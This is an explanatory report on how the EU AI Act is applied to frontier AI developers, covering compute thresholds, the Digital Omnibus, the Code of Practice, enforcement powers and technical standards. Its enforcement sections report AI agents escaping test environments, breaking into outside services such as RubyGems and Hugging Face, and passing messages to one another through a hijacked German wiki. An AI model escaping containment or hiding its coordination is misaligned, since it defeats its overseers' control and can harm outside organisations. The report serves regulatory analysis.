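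Critics object that computing is a poor measure of danger. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* says thresholds such as 10²⁵ are arbitrary and lack a scientific basis. Developers can also make a model more capable without adding to the count, for example by letting the finished model work longer on each question. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that such techniques could let companies avoid the extra duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on companies' own figures. CERRE argues that using a single number departs from the Act's original principle of treating all technologies alike.

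Even so, computing power is easier to track than the alternatives. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, accepts it as a measure for now because the quantity of training data is an even worse guide to a model's abilities. The submission asks for a capability test as an option, but acknowledges that current benchmarks are unreliable. Computing power can also be used as a measure before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues discuss having providers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a training run.

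### Raising the threshold by delegated act

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by using a *delegated act*, which amends details of a law under a power granted in that law. Commission officials write the draft, consult experts from the member states and normally publish it for four weeks of comments. After the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can reject the act but cannot rewrite it, so an outsider who wants a different threshold has to persuade the Commission before adoption.

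France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold, along with adding a way to rebut the classification. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But by April the Commission had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

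One reason to change the threshold is that it dates from 2023 and no longer picks out only the most advanced models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted about 20 models above it in early 2025, and Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The counts are uncertain, because the Epoch AI estimates that CSIS used gave only about 18 in May 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically, since the Act contains no formula for adjusting it. Raising it would free Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption and let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models. It would also exempt models that become dangerous through better training methods rather than more computing, unless the Commission designated them individually.

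### The Digital Omnibus

Changing the Act beyond such details requires another law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments to the AI Act and related laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The process took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The Council settled its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March, so outsiders had about four months to influence either position.

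The main change delayed the duties for *high-risk* AI systems. For systems with sensitive uses such as hiring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The start dates for general-purpose models' duties and for the enforcement of those duties did not change, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

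The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting on time would have raised costs without giving companies a clear way to meet the duties. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister whose government held the Council presidency, said the deal would cut companies' recurring administrative costs and create legal certainty, as quoted in CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*.

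But the delay also leaves people without the Act's high-risk protections for longer when software screens their job applications, and companies that prepared on time get no advantage over those that waited. It also means more systems will be exempt after the duties begin, because a high-risk system already on the market by then doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Repeated delays could also give companies a reason to slow down the standards work that a start date depends on.

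Parliament accepted the need for more time but asked for fixed dates in place of the Commission's flexible ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), and the final law has fixed dates. The negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreed over how the Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They eventually moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission now has to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The negotiators were short of time because the original duties were due on 2 August 2026, and the amendments took effect six days before that date.

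The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one area. Parliament's position included a ban on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The final law contains this ban and another on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans cover systems built for the purpose and any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards. Developers of ordinary image generators therefore have to take precautions too.

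The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times (2026) reported. The Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply the bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027.

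## How the EU turns its law into duties for frontier developers and enforces them

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk in less than a page. It requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline, and it does not specify which tests are enough. The Code of Practice gives those details, and the AI Office checks whether providers comply.

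### Drafting the Code of Practice

The AI Office gave the drafting to 13 independent experts, whom it appointed in autumn 2024 as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Nearly 1,000 participants signed up, including developers, academics, campaigners and publishers.

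The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took written comments on each. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

Participants had no vote, so an outsider could change the text by persuading a chair with a good replacement sentence and a technical reason for it, without first winning over a ministry or a member of Parliament. But access was unequal because model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained that this favoured big technology companies. The Act itself gives providers a special role by letting the AI Office invite them to help draw up a code while other groups "support" the process.

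### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it and trains such a model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the threshold. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce risks, who is responsible, and at which points in development it will run extra tests. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.
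2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company also has to look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.
3. It evaluates the model. Testers have to try to bring out its full abilities, for example by giving it the tools that an attacker would use. The company combines the results with other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
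4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set beforehand. These usually take the form of tiers of capability. One tier might be that the model can guide a biology student through work that normally needs an expert. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go on to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk.
5. It adds safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and protects the model's parameters against theft by outsiders and by its own staff.
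6. It brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or an early search found nobody qualified. The results go into a report that the AI Office should normally have by the time of release.
7. It reports serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

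The fourth step gives companies the most discretion. The Code requires tiers but lets each company propose its own, so two developers could test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule. The AI Office can challenge a lenient tier, but it needs technical staff who can explain why the tier is too high.

The reporting deadlines also have a gap. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode does not clearly fit the Code's categories of security breach or serious harm. The episode may still be an early sign of loss of control, one of the four risks that the Code's signatories must assess.

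### Signatories and critics

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X, which Elon Musk owns along with the developer xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

Meta objected in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act contains no five-day deadline or capability tiers, but it calls for a code to fill in such details, and a company that dislikes them can comply in another way, though that may be more work. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission's guidelines offer signatories more trust, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information. xAI objected mostly to the copyright chapter,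 which it considered an overreach. Many authors' and publishers' groups thought the chapter protected them too little.

Civil society groups and several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the March 2025 draft made it optional to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination. The final text partly meets their objection by requiring companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but the four listed risks are the only ones that companies must assess in every case.

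Oxford researchers found that the Code overlaps with companies' existing frameworks. This finding is hard to reconcile with industry's complaint of overreach, and it supports campaigners who wanted the Code to require more. OpenAI signed the Code but still asks for a "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based approach" in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, mostly through the AI Office. Four articles of the Act set out the Commission's powers.

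| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | When it finds a breach or a serious risk |
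| 101 | Fine the provider | When a provider breaks the rules or obstructs the steps above, intentionally or through negligence |

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Making one takes the Commission little effort, and it can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer alone.

Article 92 goes much further. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July, allows access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators try.

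Before appointing outside experts for this work, the Commission must consider whether they had contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and that many people with that skill learned it by working for developers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. For example, a provider that offered to disconnect all its hacking tests from the internet would have to do so. In urgent cases, if the Commission sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, the July rules let it act before opening formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market.

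A fine takes longer because the Commission first sends the provider preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. It can fine a provider for conduct from the past five years. Each new request or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### How large a fine can be

Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. With T for turnover, the maximum is

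F = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal when T is €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03), so the fixed sum matters only for providers with a lower turnover.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

A small provider could lose 15% of a year's turnover, while one with €40 billion in annual turnover could lose about 3%. Legal commentators disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to provide information or access. Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3% or €15 million, which matches Article 101 as adopted in 2024.

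A maximum fine of €1.2 billion deters a company only if the fine is likely enough. Suppose compliance costs the large provider €50 million a year. If it expects the maximum fine, ignoring the rule saves money only when the yearly chance of a fine is below about 4% (50 ÷ 1,200). If it expects a tenth of the maximum, that threshold rises to about 42%. The AI Office can therefore get more compliance from a reputation for opening cases and setting substantial fines than from the maximum set in law.

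Losing the EU market would cost this provider more than a fine. If it had the same EU share and profit margin as the invented company that considered leaving Europe, about 16 weeks off the market would cost it as much as the largest possible fine. But withdrawal would also deprive European customers of the model, and they would complain to the Commission and their own governments.

### The first months of enforcement

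The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq dates them 29 August and describes two sets. The first asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure their models, whether they let independent outsiders evaluate them, and how they monitor use after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Chinese companies were among the recipients of the August requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

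In May, Christoph had suggested asking every signatory how it was keeping its commitments, but the Commission was more selective. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers. Being selective saved work for a small office, but asking companies the same questions would have given it answers it could compare.

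After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Euronews reported in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Each company received two requests, and the replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

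In early December, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine but would not establish that either company had broken the law.

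In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act required, according to Soares, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). The reporting duty already applied then, though the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking it. OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay".

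### Models that escape from a test

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will probably depend on whether the Act covers a model that its developer was still testing, a question on which lawyers disagree.

The Act is product law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels interviewed by Soares, points out that it is built around acts such as "placing on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models made and used solely for scientific research. The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to collect data, and an accidental break-in does not fit that definition well.

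The Commission reads the duties more broadly. It told Soares that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its 2025 guidelines already took this position, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). Article 55 partly supports this reading, because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the break-ins would count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

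A Commission official has also taken a narrower position, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This is hard to reconcile with duties that begin at pre-training. If the rules apply only once a model escapes, the developer had no duty under the Act to build a secure test environment beforehand, even though doing so might have prevented the escape.

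The answer may also depend on the model. If the provider already sold the model in the EU, or did so later, the Commission can argue that the testing was part of a regulated product's lifecycle. A model that never leaves the company is harder to cover, and according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even such models may fall under the Act. The preamble leaves some room for this, because it exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. An internal model that writes much of the code for a commercial one might not qualify for the exemption. Pistillo (2025) sets out four ways to bring internal models within the Act, and the objections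 to each, in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its usual remedies are poorly suited to the case. It cannot withdraw a model that nobody sells, and a company can say that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should instead specify what providers must do to prevent the next incident, possibly including limits on internet access. The Commission could write such limits into a binding commitment and avoid years in court over the Act's scope, but that would leave the scope uncertain for the next company that has an accident.

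### The scientific panel

The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, according to its release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast of the Brussels effect. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

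The scientific panel's main power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, which means 31 people on a full panel. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act or close the alert. An alert can also prompt the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the computing threshold.

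Only a third of the panel's members need to agree for the member in charge of a task to ask the AI Office to request information from a provider. The office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and it has to give reasons.

The panel is one of the better entry points for an outsider with technical evidence. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, so a researcher who has found a dangerous capability can take the results to a few of them without waiting for a consultation. Three members can also ask for a public-interest hearing with outside groups, and the Commission has to publish the hearing's participants and conclusions. Joining the panel is harder, because members may not have provider ties that could compromise their independence, and they come mostly from Europe. They serve renewable two-year terms.

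Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain directly to the AI Office. They may notice a fault before any regulator does, but they have reasons not to report a supplier they depend on.

### Signs that enforcement is working or failing

The number of fines will at first be a poor measure of how well the AI Act is being enforced. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Platforms still took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission's requests for information and preliminary findings.

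An evaluation under Article 92 would be a better early sign, because it would test whether the AI Office can get access to a frontier model and learn something the company had not already told it. That takes skilled people, and before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

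A settlement would be a good sign if it bound the developer to isolate its test systems and let an outside expert check them, because that would change what the developer does. A promise to "strengthen safeguards" would be almost impossible to enforce. It would also be a good sign if companies began to report incidents before journalists or researchers found them. A low number of reports would mean little by itself, since companies may be having fewer accidents or hiding more of them.

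If Meta, which did not sign the Code, receives no more scrutiny than the companies that did, those companies have less reason to stay in.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The six-month period ends in early February 2027, shortly after the latest date that Bloomberg's sources gave for proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission must decide whether to open proceedings while under pressure from the US. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". If January passes without proceedings or an explanation, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the evidence was weak, the law did not apply, or the Commission wanted to avoid a trade dispute.

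## How technical standards are written and what force they have

The Code of Practice gives frontier developers the details that the AI Act leaves out. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU relies on technical standards to provide the details. A *technical standard* is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or methods that companies can choose to follow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for worldwide use. In Europe, the recognised bodies are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

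### How a voluntary document gains force

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company can show that it complies with the law by following a *harmonised standard*, which a European body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers (a *presumption of conformity*). The Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards explain that the authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the law. A company can still comply in another way, but it has to show that it meets the requirements.

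The presumption can also save a company the cost of an outside assessment. Under Article 43, the maker of a biometric identification system can assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards, but otherwise needs an independent assessor. According to Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, nearly all manufacturers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments of certain cybersecurity duties until a harmonised standard became available in 2025.

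Customers in any country can also make any standard binding through a contract. A hospital or ministry, for example, can require its suppliers to be certified, which means that an independent auditor has checked them against the standard. A supplier that agrees to this condition and then ignores the standard is in breach of contract.

Courts can use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though a judge may decide that meeting it was not enough. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2016 in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over building stone, holding that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law.

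Trade rules favour international standards over regional ones. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A country without AI rules therefore has a reason to start from an ISO standard, and the EU may have to justify departing from one. But the agreement covers goods, and it is unclear how far it applies to a model that customers use over the internet.

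### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC have a joint committee for AI, JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. The procedure is in the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook.

| Stage | Text | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and at least five must supply experts |
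| Preparation | Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies send comments, sometimes in several rounds |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | National bodies vote and comment within 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final Draft International Standard | National bodies vote on the finished text within 8 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish the text |

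Standards projects are normally meant to finish in 18, 24 or 36 months. As with a law, outsiders can influence the text most while it is an early draft. By the final ballot, national bodies can only accept or reject the whole text. A committee can skip that ballot if the draft passes an earlier vote, called the enquiry, and needs no technical changes.

A standard passes its final ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

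Suppose 20 participating members vote for a text, 7 vote against and 3 abstain. That makes 27 votes:

In favour: 20 ÷ 27 = 74.1%

Against: 7 ÷ 27 = 25.9%

The text has well over two-thirds in favour but still fails, because more than a quarter of the votes are negative. The committee then has to revise it, publish it as a document of lower status or drop it.

The text would have passed if just one of the three abstaining members had voted in favour, because the negative share would then have been exactly 25% (7 ÷ 28). It would also have passed if one opponent had abstained or given no technical reason for its vote. Someone who wants to stop a weak standard should therefore give the national body a specific technical objection to submit with its vote.

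### The European route

CEN and CENELEC created a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally asked them for AI Act standards in May 2023 and sent a revised request in 2025. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21 can adopt an international standard where one fits the law, and otherwise writes its own.

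Experts nominated by national bodies write the drafts in working groups. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they have no vote and do not draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

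A finished draft goes to a *public enquiry*, in which each national body collects comments from anyone interested and then votes. The committee normally revises the text before the national bodies hold a second, *formal vote*. After adoption, the Commission checks the standard against the law. Its checklist requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. If a member state or the European Parliament later objects, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

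The European Commission cannot rewrite a standard's technical content. It can refuse to cite a poor standard, but then companies lose an easy way to comply and the Commission gets the blame for the delay. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it write its own *common specifications* instead. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to do so, although it said it would reconsider if the standards proved inadequate.

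### EN 18286 and the shortened procedure

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this route for the AI Act. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and records for designing, testing, changing and monitoring their products. The standard describes how to set one up.

The original deadline for all the requested standards was April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed it and the Commission set a new one of August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat, attributes the delay to technical difficulty, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts new to drafting standards. Smith adds that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. Standards in other fields can also take a long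 time. Smith mentions that the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures on 14–16 October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The measures also allowed the formal vote on the AI Act standards to be skipped if the public enquiry had a positive result. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October, according to Longterm Wiki.

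The experts were already having heated debates about working methods, participation rules and governance, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. One objection to the shortcut is that a few people would finish texts that hundreds had been negotiating. Another is that a fault discovered during the enquiry could remain in the published standard. If the Commission then cited that standard, companies could rely on the faulty text until a new version replaced it. ISO is stricter and lets a committee skip the final ballot only if it makes no technical changes after the enquiry.

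CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would still see the six drafts before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They also pointed out that companies needed the standards soon. This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group, but it does less to justify postponing comments. Under the shortcut, a comment alone might not change anything until the next edition, so an outsider who found a serious fault had to persuade national bodies to vote against the draft.

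It is unclear whether the national bodies skipped the formal vote on EN 18286. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a vote on formal approval as closing on 11 June 2026, but this could be an administrative record rather than evidence that a ballot took place.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The process took 41 months from the first request. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that companies applying the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17. Because the EU postponed the high-risk duties, companies have more than a year to prepare before those duties apply.

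The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers only quality management. A company that sells hiring software and fully follows the standard must still show separately that the software is accurate and that a person can oversee it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", but also calls it one of the first building blocks of a larger set.

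### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, in December 2023. Companies can get a certificate for it from an independent auditor, who checks whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews and improves its own procedures. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

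The certificate shows that an organisation's management system meets the standard. The auditor need not test whether a particular model can write malware or help with a biological weapon, so the certificate does not show that the model is safe.

The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not meet Article 17 of the AI Act. It found that the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

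Suppose a company's hiring software might reject qualified applicants over 50. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company should assess the effect on applicants, but it has considerable freedom to decide which risks to accept in view of its own objectives. Under the AI Act, it has to meet legal requirements that protect the applicants even if doing so doesn't help the business. Much of the paperwork may be the same, so a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has a head start on EN 18286, but its certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

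### Joining a national committee

To take part in SC 42 or JTC 21, individuals must apply to their country's standards body, which runs a *mirror committee* that follows the international or European committee. The mirror committee decides the country's vote and comments, and can nominate its members as experts to the working groups. British experts can still take part in European drafting, because the British Standards Institution (BSI) remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit.

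ETSI, by contrast, lets companies and other organisations join directly and take part in its technical work. Since 2022, EU law has reserved the main decisions on harmonised standards for national standards bodies, which limits the companies' formal power. In any case, the Commission sent its AI Act request only to CEN and CENELEC.

The easiest way to take part is to comment during a public enquiry, which doesn't require membership. Commenting on a long draft might take a day or two.

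Serving on a committee takes much more time. Reading drafts, attending calls and writing comments on one standard takes roughly half a day a week, or about 45 working days over two years. Fees vary by country. BSI does not charge its committee members, while Germany's DIN asks most participants for a yearly contribution that can exceed a thousand euros. Most meetings on software standards are at least partly online, but travel to plenary meetings can still cost more than the fee.

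Taking part in standards work uses working time that an academic or a small charity may be unable to spare, while a company gives up little relative to the influence it gains over rules it will have to follow. The EU-funded programme StandICT has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, or roughly €7,800 each, mainly to take part in international standards work. The European Commission says the programme's next call will focus on AI and harmonised standards.

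An applicant should first find out which drafts are still open, which can be difficult. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all current projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies. Smith has built a public website that tracks the AI Act standards and their expected dates.

### Who sits in the room

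In a January 2025 study, Corporate Europe Observatory classified 55% of JTC 21's 143 members as representatives of companies or consultancies. The Observatory argued that large technology companies in particular had too much influence over rules that affect fundamental rights.

According to the Commission, a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness found almost the opposite, with civil society, public authorities, academics and independents making up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ partly because consultants who work alone might call themselves independent, while the Observatory would count them with business. The survey's results also depend on who answered it.

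Neither count measures influence very well. National bodies cast the votes, and a multinational company can have employees on several countries' mirror committees. People with paid time to attend every drafting call have more influence than those who join twice a year. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work. Both receive EU grants for standards work on all subjects, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €833,000 for ECOS. The trade unions' confederation receives €366,000.

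The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical knowledge and industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the specifications. It also points out that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. These are good reasons to have engineers from industry on the committee, but they do not explain why the public should not be able to find out who employs them.

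Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name the clients they represent. The Commission replied that it did not hold the information, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

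In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that the Commission must protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. But by the time a standard has legal effect, the experts have already made the important choices. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to drafts and minutes.

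On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency in the standards bodies' work on AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to act, but a legislative proposal from the Commission may achieve more. It would add transparency duties, require free access to standards developed under EU law and strengthen the obligation to include civil society and academics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so people who want the committee's minutes published can suggest amendments.

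### Standards for frontier models

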